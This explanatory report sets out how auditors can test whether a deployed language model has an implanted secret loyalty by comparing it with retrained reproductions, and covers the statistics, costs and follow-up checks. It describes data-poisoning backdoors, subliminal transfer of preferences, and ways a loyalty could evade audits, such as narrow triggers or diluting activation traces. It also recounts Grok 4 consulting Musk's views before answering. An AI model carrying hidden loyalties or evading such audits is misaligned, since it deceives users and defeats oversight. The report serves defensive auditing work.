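The formula can fail badly if the spread doesn't follow a bell curve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three honest runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Suppose the deployed model was the run that scored 68.7, and a team had only the other two as reproductions. The standard deviation of the two reproductions is 0.14, so even with the multiplier of 15.6 the threshold is only 2.2 points. The deployed model is 7.6 points below their average, so the team would wrongly flag it.

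If all three runs are treated as reproductions, the standard deviation is 4.4 points and the threshold is about 22 points. A deployed model could then score from 52 to 95.6 without failing. One low run therefore determines whether the test raises a false alarm or detects almost nothing.

More runs make the estimate of the spread more precise. If scores follow a bell curve, then with three runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With ten runs the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times, and with 25 it is 0.8 to 1.4. A team with fewer than ten runs should look at every score before relying on the formula. If the scores form two clusters, it should use the rank test.

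### Resampling runs and prompts together

So far, all the models have answered the same fixed list of prompts, so the team can validly test whether the deployed model is unusual on that list. The team may also want to know whether the result would hold for other prompts of the same kind, since two or three odd prompts could have caused the whole gap.

Sellam and colleagues designed their Multi-Bootstrap to account for both kinds of uncertainty. The researchers arrange the results in a grid, with a column for each training run and a row for each test item, and then proceed as follows:

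1. Draw as many runs as there are columns, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw as many test items as there are rows in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score over the chosen runs and items.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The variation among the 1,000 averages shows how uncertain the original average is.

The researchers used it to check whether pretraining BERT from scratch on the pronoun-swapped text reduced gender bias more than continuing to train existing copies on it. Average bias was 0.064 lower with pretraining from scratch. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so a difference that had looked clear could easily be due to chance.

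The Multi-Bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an average over runs, but a retraining check concerns one particular model. When only one version of a model exists, Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where its score falls relative to the repeated runs and interpreting the result conservatively, because nobody can estimate how much the score would vary if that model were trained again.

A team could adapt the method by drawing one extra reproduction in each round of resampling to stand in for the deployed model, then checking how often it lies as far from the average as the deployed model does. This requires a fair number of runs. With only three reproductions, resampling understates the standard deviation by about 18% and doesn't account for how imprecisely three runs estimate it, so the t formula is safer for a small set.

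### Testing many possible principals

A team that doesn't know which principal a loyalty serves will want to test many principals, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. If it tests 100 principals at the 5% level, it should expect about five false alarms from a model with no implanted loyalty. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it when they tested services on three kinds of prompt. For 100 principals, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The overall chance of a false alarm then stays at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. The table shows the effect on the threshold, again with a spread of 3.44 points.

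| Reproductions | Threshold for one principal (points) | Threshold for each of 100 principals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 178 |
| 10 | 8 | 19 |
| 25 | 7 | 14 |

With three reproductions, the corrected test cannot flag anything measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The rank test would need even more reproductions, 1,999 of them, to reach a p-value of 0.0005.

The team can avoid this by testing all the principals together. It averages each principal's score over all the models, including the deployed one, and subtracts that average from each model's score. Each model's result is its largest excess for any principal, and the team ranks the models by that result. The deployed model and the reproductions are all scored on the same 100 principals in this way, so 19 reproductions are again enough to reach 0.05. The drawback is that the deployed model's largest excess has to be greater than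 every reproduction's, even when those are for other principals. Scores should also vary between runs by similar amounts for each principal, or the principals with the most variable scores will have too much influence on the ranking.

Fisher's method merges many p-values into one, but it is unsafe here because it assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that this assumption fails when many suspects share the same reference set, because an unrepresentative set affects every result. When the reference set is large and there are three times as many suspects as reference examples, a test that should give 5% false alarms gives 20.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases, remains valid on average in that setting. However, Bates and colleagues' proof is for many independent suspects, so it does not cover a search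 for many principals in one model.

Confirming a suspicious result with new prompts is useful but doesn't replace the correction. Suppose the deployed model appears to favour one of the 100 politicians. New prompts will show whether the first set happened to produce misleading answers. But if the model's random seed gave it a harmless preference for that politician, the preference will appear on every new set of prompts. The team picked that name because it was the most extreme of 100, so it still has to correct for all 100.

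### Why the team should fix the test in advance

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the team counts every test it could have reported. If the team tries several prompt lists, scoring rules and comparison names, then reports only the most striking combination, it has still run many tests. Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the scores raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

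The team should therefore write down its choices before it examines the deployed model's results:

- the principals, prompts and comparison names
- how it will score the answers
- how many reproductions it will train, and what counts as a failed run
- which test it will use, in which direction, and the threshold

Discarding a low-scoring reproduction as a failed run because it "looks wrong" narrows the spread and makes the deployed model look more unusual. Defining failed runs by training loss alone avoids this if the team applies the definition to every run. Training extra reproductions whenever a result is borderline also raises the false-alarm rate, unless the plan allows for it.

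Writing down predictions also makes it easier to notice when they fail. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that carefully selected training examples would beat a random selection of the same size by more than two points. The difference was half a point, far smaller than the spread between seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* separates predictions made beforehand from patterns noticed later, such as how often a lead of 10 to 20 points reverses in another run.

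Publishing the full plan early would let the company train its model to behave well on the prompts in it. The team can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, then release the plan with the results so that anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

### The cost of enough reproductions

Few organisations could afford this many reproductions of a large model. Each of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models took about 15,000 processor-hours, so ten reproductions would take 150,000 hours and 19 would take 285,000. Ten full reproductions of a frontier model would require roughly ten times the computing of the original final run, but would not repeat the spending on research and failed attempts.

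Most teams will therefore need a substitute for at least some of the reproductions.

| Substitute | What the team has to assume |
|---|---|
| Repeat the recipe on smaller models | The spread is no larger at full size |
| Repeat only post-training | The deployed model's base model is honest, and the reproductions share it |
| Use the spread from earlier runs | The new recipe, prompts and scores vary by about the same amount |
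| Combine the spread over many names | Honest runs vary equally and independently for each name |

A team could train 20 small models to measure the spread, then train one or two at full size. The evidence that the spread carries over to larger models is mixed, since next-token predictions become more alike as models grow but some other measures don't. Small models may also lack the ability being tested. If a small model can't give political advice, its answers won't show how much a large model's advice varies.

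In the refusal experiments, one pretraining run cost about as much as 25 repetitions of post-training. If the deployed model and all the reproductions share a base model, the team only needs to repeat post-training and measure the spread it adds. The published variance breakdown suggests that sharing a base model would reduce the standard deviation of the average refusal rate from 3.44 to roughly 2.1 points, and ten reproductions would then give a threshold of about five points. Models that share a base model correlate almost perfectly, but the correlation ignores the overall level of refusal, so the standard deviation falls less than the correlation might suggest.

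Each full reproduction needs its own pretraining run. If the team pretrains one new base model and post-trains it ten times, the spread of the ten results leaves out the differences between base models. With the figures above, the team would then flag nearly 30% of deployed models that have no implanted loyalty, instead of 5%. Each reproduction should also have exactly one post-training run, as the deployed model does, because averaging over several would make the reproductions vary less than single runs do.

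**Spread from earlier runs.** If the team already knows the standard deviation σ, it can replace *t* · *s* with 1.96σ and run the test with only one reproduction. For σ = 3.44 points, the threshold is 1.96 × 3.44 × √2, or about 9.5 points. A company that retrained an earlier model several times could publish the spread, and Madaan and colleagues' finding that the spread stayed roughly constant during training gives some support for reusing it. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos caution that applying their own figure to other model families is an assumption. If the true spread is twice the borrowed one, about a third of honest models will fail. A company under investigation also has an incentive to report a large spread, which would raise the threshold, so the team should prefer figures from models that it or another outsider trained.

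The team can estimate the spread between runs more precisely by pooling data from many names. Three reproductions give only three scores for the suspected principal, but they also give three for every comparison name. Suppose the team scores each of 50 comparable politicians relative to the others, which removes a model's general tendencies. Each name provides two degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, or about 100 in total. The multiplier then falls from 5.0 to about 2.3, so three reproductions give nearly the same threshold as ten would for a single name. The gain will be smaller if the names aren't independent, for instance because a run that favours one conservative politician tends to favour the others. It disappears if the principal is much more obscure than the comparison names, because honest runs differ more on rare names.

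If a team can run only a few full reproductions, combining the spread over names is probably the best of these options. It measures the actual recipe at full size, and the team can partly check the method's assumptions by seeing whether some names vary much more than others.

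## What a match or a mismatch means

A match means the team found no difference larger than honest runs of the recipe would produce, and a mismatch means it found one. Neither result settles whether the deployed model has a secret loyalty. Two matching models may both contain the same loyalty, and a model with no secret loyalty may differ from its reproductions for innocent reasons.

### How much a match rules out

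A match limits how large a loyalty's effect can be on the prompts the team used. With three reproductions and a spread of 3.44 points, the threshold for a mismatch is about 17 points. If the deployed model scores 4 points above the reproductions' average, any effect from −13 to +21 points is compatible with the result. The team should publish that range, because reporting only "no difference found" would suggest that the test ruled out much more than it did.

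The range applies only to prompts like those in the test. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations shows a behaviour, the team can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 similar conversations. A loyalty that needs a password or activates only under narrow conditions, like those in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, could still be present.

### Loyalties that both models inherit

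A reproduction trained on poisoned data is likely to be poisoned too. The best evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Banerjee and Aarne cite. Souly's team pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a few poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish whenever the phrase appears and behaves normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

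The researchers trained every configuration with three seeds, which amounts to a small retraining check. A team comparing one of the 250-document models with the two others trained on the same data would have seen all three respond to the trigger and found a match.

Changing the data order is also unlikely to protect a reproduction from poisoned data. In further tests on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers introduced poisoned data a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches.

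Implanting a loyalty may take more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, though they tested this only on smaller models and only with supervised fine-tuning. Putting the poison in the post-training data avoids that problem. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

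### Data that affect the original more than the copy

Some documented data could implant a loyalty in the deployed model but have little effect on a reproduction. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes experiments in which a "teacher" model was trained to favour a certain animal and then wrote sequences of numbers, on which a "student" was fine-tuned. The researchers measured how much more likely the student was to produce the animal's name than control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives their results for small Pythia models.

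| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Suppose the original trainers gave a copy of their own base model a loyalty and used that copy to write part of the post-training data. The deployed model, built on the same base, could absorb the loyalty from text that looks harmless. A full reproduction with new starting weights would probably absorb much less, so the team would see a mismatch even though it had used exactly the documented data. A reproduction that started from the company's base model would match the deployed model. Forethought's 2026 agenda raises a similar possibility, in which an attacker with access to a half-trained model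 searches for innocuous data that push those particular weights towards disloyalty.

Nobody appears to have transferred a loyalty to a politician in this way, and such a loyalty is very different from an animal preference in a model with 160 million parameters. But the result is a good reason to do at least one full reproduction as well as the cheaper kind that shares a base model.

### Favouritism that nobody implanted

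A recipe can also produce favouritism by accident. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's model Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's opinions before it answered some contentious questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* refers to a deployed model that systematically searched for one person's views in this way. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not officially instructed the model to follow Musk. The software developer Simon Willison, who documented the behaviour on his blog, thought there was a good chance it was unintended.

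According to a statement from xAI reproduced by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because it could identify itself as xAI's Grok 4, looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model not to rely on the stated beliefs of the company or Musk, and said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model. This incident is separate from the earlier prompt change concerning Musk and Donald Trump.

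If xAI's explanation is correct, a reproduction would probably do the same, provided it also learned who had made it and could search the web. The two models would then match, which would suggest that the behaviour came from the recipe and not from a hidden step. But users would still get answers influenced by Musk's views. If the team had removed the company's name from the training data or tested without a search tool, the reproduction would not show the behaviour and the deployed model would look tampered with.

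The team should report how strongly the reproductions themselves favour the principal, as well as how much they differ from the deployed model, because the difference alone doesn't show a preference that both share.

Ordinary training text produces shared leanings of this kind. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Pythia models that differed only in their seed for social stereotypes. Their overall bias scores had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. The paper also found that other Pythia and OLMo models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training text. Scores for narrower categories varied much more between seeds, with those for stereotypes about physical appearance ranging over 19 points, compared with 4 for the whole test. So a broad leaning in the data will tend to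 appear in every run, while a leaning on one narrow subject may not.

### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Most alarms will be false if tampering is rare. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 models, of which 100 have an implanted loyalty, and its test flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 90 models with an implanted loyalty and 495 without one, so only about 15% of the alarms will be real. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate several possible causes.

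| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The gap is close to the threshold |
| The deployed model is an outlier run | The original training record contains a loss spike, or the model is also unusual on unrelated tests |
| An undocumented but innocent change to the recipe | The models differ on many subjects that have nothing to do with the principal |
| Different hardware or software | The gap shrinks when both models run on the same machine at the same precision |
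| Tampering | The gap favours one principal, and the documented training does not reproduce it |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, an innocent data set may happen to praise one politician, and an attacker may have changed other behaviour as a side effect.

Outliers are common enough to matter, since two of the ten largest PolyPythias models went wrong. Undocumented changes are probably even more common, judging by how hard Sellam and colleagues found it to match the original BERT.

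Training software can also cause a mismatch. If the team trains every reproduction with the same version of the same library, a quirk in that library will shift them all in the same direction. The spread among the reproductions won't reveal the shift, and the deployed model will look different from the rest. Training one or two reproductions with the company's own software would help rule this out.

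### The order of follow-up checks

The team should first confirm that both models ran with the same numerical precision, sampling settings and system prompt. After that, a sensible order is:

1. **Repeat the measurement on fresh prompts.** This costs little and shows whether a few odd prompts caused the gap, though not whether the model's seed did.
2. **Check whether the gap consistently favours one principal.** The team swaps in other names, reverses the user's aims and tries other kinds of task. If the model treats many people unusually well, a general change in its training is the likelier explanation.
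3. **Add reruns.** If the plan allows for them, more reproductions can reveal whether honest runs sometimes score as high as the deployed model.
4. **Repeat post-training from the original's base model.** This helps to find the stage at which the difference enters.
5. **Inspect the logged training data.** By now the team knows whom the favouritism benefits and roughly where it came from, so it knows what to search for.

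In the fourth check, the team post-trains the company's base model several times from the documented data. If none of the resulting models favours the principal, the difference between them and the deployed model probably entered after pretraining, through undocumented data, a later round of fine-tuning or a swapped model. Chance is a weaker explanation here than in a full retraining, because changing only the post-training seed tends to change behaviour less.

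If the new models do favour the principal, the result is harder to interpret. Someone may have poisoned pretraining, or the base model may have acquired a harmless preference from its own seed. The post-training data may also instil the preference only in that base model, as in subliminal learning. The team can test for this by replacing any model-written data with equivalent text from an unrelated model and running post-training again. It can test for poisoned pretraining by rerunning short stretches of pretraining between checkpoints.

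Inspecting the data comes last because it is very unlikely to succeed without a lead. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 620,000 would be poisoned in the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Searching for every document that mentions the suspected principal is far more practical, though it would miss subliminal data.

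The team also needs to know that it has all the data. Forethought recommends a tamper-proof record partly so that a company can save everything and use it in audits after training. If the team can see such a record from the start, it should compare the record with the documented data immediately, since this takes little effort and could reveal missing data.

When the team finds suspicious documents, it can retrain without them and see whether the favouritism disappears. It should remove as little as possible, because a change after a large removal is weak evidence that the removed text contained the cause. For example, when Yahia and colleagues left Reddit out of the training data, gender bias moved closer to neutral on two tests, but racial bias moved in opposite directions on those tests.

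### Whether looking inside the models helps

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting activations, are small networks that learn to rebuild each list from a few items in a large dictionary of "features". Ideally, each feature represents something recognisable, such as legal language or a particular city. An investigator might hope to find a feature for loyalty to the principal in the deployed model but not in the reproductions.

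Separately trained models are hard to compare because they arrange their activations differently. For example, one model might use the first number in its activations for "this text is about France" and the second for "this is a question", while another does the reverse. A tool that reads the first number would then detect France in one model and questions in the other. Real models spread concepts across hundreds or thousands of numbers, so their arrangements can differ by any rotation of the activation space.

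McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models. An autoencoder trained on one seed usually failed on the others. In the later layers, it rebuilt their activations less accurately than always guessing the average. McCann then used a sample of text to find the single rotation that best aligned two models. With that rotation applied, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the activations.

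A high share of explained variance doesn't prove that two models share features. On a much smaller model, McCann's autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations. When McCann tracked individual features in the Pythia models, their activity in one model had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 with their activity in another, even after the rotation. Some basic mechanisms do recur, but they are much less specific than a loyalty to one politician. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention heads that attend to the previous token appear at about the same point in training in every seed of the smallest Pythia model.

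Training an autoencoder also depends on a random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions and mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation.

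Larger dictionaries are less repeatable across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match under another seed fell from 92% in a dictionary of 512 features to 55% in one of 32,768. A loyalty to one person may get its own feature only in a large dictionary. If a team trained two autoencoders of the larger size on the same deployed model with different seeds, nearly half the features in one could seem to be missing from the other.

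Another approach is to train one dictionary on two models at once, with some features reserved for each. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* with a Llama and a Qwen model, which come from different companies and share no checkpoint. They found a feature exclusive to Qwen that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. This feature appeared in all five runs of the method, while some narrower political features appeared in only two or three. Most of the features labelled as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether those that did came from deliberate training. A team using this method would also have to apply it to pairs of reproductions to learn how many "exclusive" features honest runs produce.

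The comparison is much easier when two models share a checkpoint, because fine-tuning largely preserves the arrangement of the activations. The team can then subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes this for 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as teaching them false facts about baking. The researchers averaged the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and translated the result into words, which for a baking model included "culinary". An AI agent given this information identified specific details of the training more than 30 times as well as agents that could only question the models.

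For a retraining check, the best models to look inside are therefore those from the fourth follow-up check, which share the original's base. However, the same researchers found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so an attacker could use this as a defence.

### An invented case, from alarm to verdict

In this invented example, a regulator suspects that a company's assistant favours a state governor. Before testing, the regulator writes a plan that names the governor and 40 comparable politicians, and trains five full reproductions. The score is the percentage of favourable answers about the governor minus the average percentage for the other politicians.

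The reproductions average 2 points with a standard deviation of 3.4, which gives a threshold of 10.3. The deployed model scores 14, which is 12 points above their average. This gap triggers an alarm, and the team begins its follow-up checks.

The gap is 11 points on fresh prompts, so the choice of original prompts did not cause it. The team then replaces the governor with each of the other 40 politicians. The deployed model crosses the threshold for two of them, in favour of one and against the other, which is about what chance would produce.

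The plan allows five more reproductions after an alarm and requires the deployed model to fail again when compared with all ten. Because it has to fail both tests, the extra runs can't raise the false-alarm rate above 5%. Over all the prompts, the ten reproductions average 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 3.7, and the threshold falls to 8.8. The deployed model scores 13.5, which is above the threshold and still 11 points above the reproductions' average.

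The company now supplies its base model, and the team post-trains it ten times from the documented data. The results average 3 points with a standard deviation of 2, which puts the threshold at 4.7 points from the average. The deployed model is 10.5 points away, so the difference almost certainly entered after pretraining. Subtracting the new models' activations from the deployed model's yields words associated with newspapers and interviews.

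The company had refused to open its full training log because of contracts with its data suppliers, but it now agrees. The team searches the post-training records for the governor's name and finds 4,000 questions and answers based on a regional newspaper that supports the governor. Someone added them in the last week of training, and the documentation doesn't mention them.

To check whether these examples are the cause, the team adds them to the recipe and post-trains the base model ten more times. The average rises to 12.5 points, close to the deployed model's 13.5. If it had risen only to 6, the newspaper examples would have accounted for less than a third of the gap, and the team would have had to look for other causes.

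The regulator can conclude that the documentation was incomplete and that the undocumented data caused the favouritism. Retraining cannot show whether an employee wanted to help the governor or just wanted better answers about local news. To find that out, the regulator has to establish who added the examples, who approved them and why nobody recorded them.
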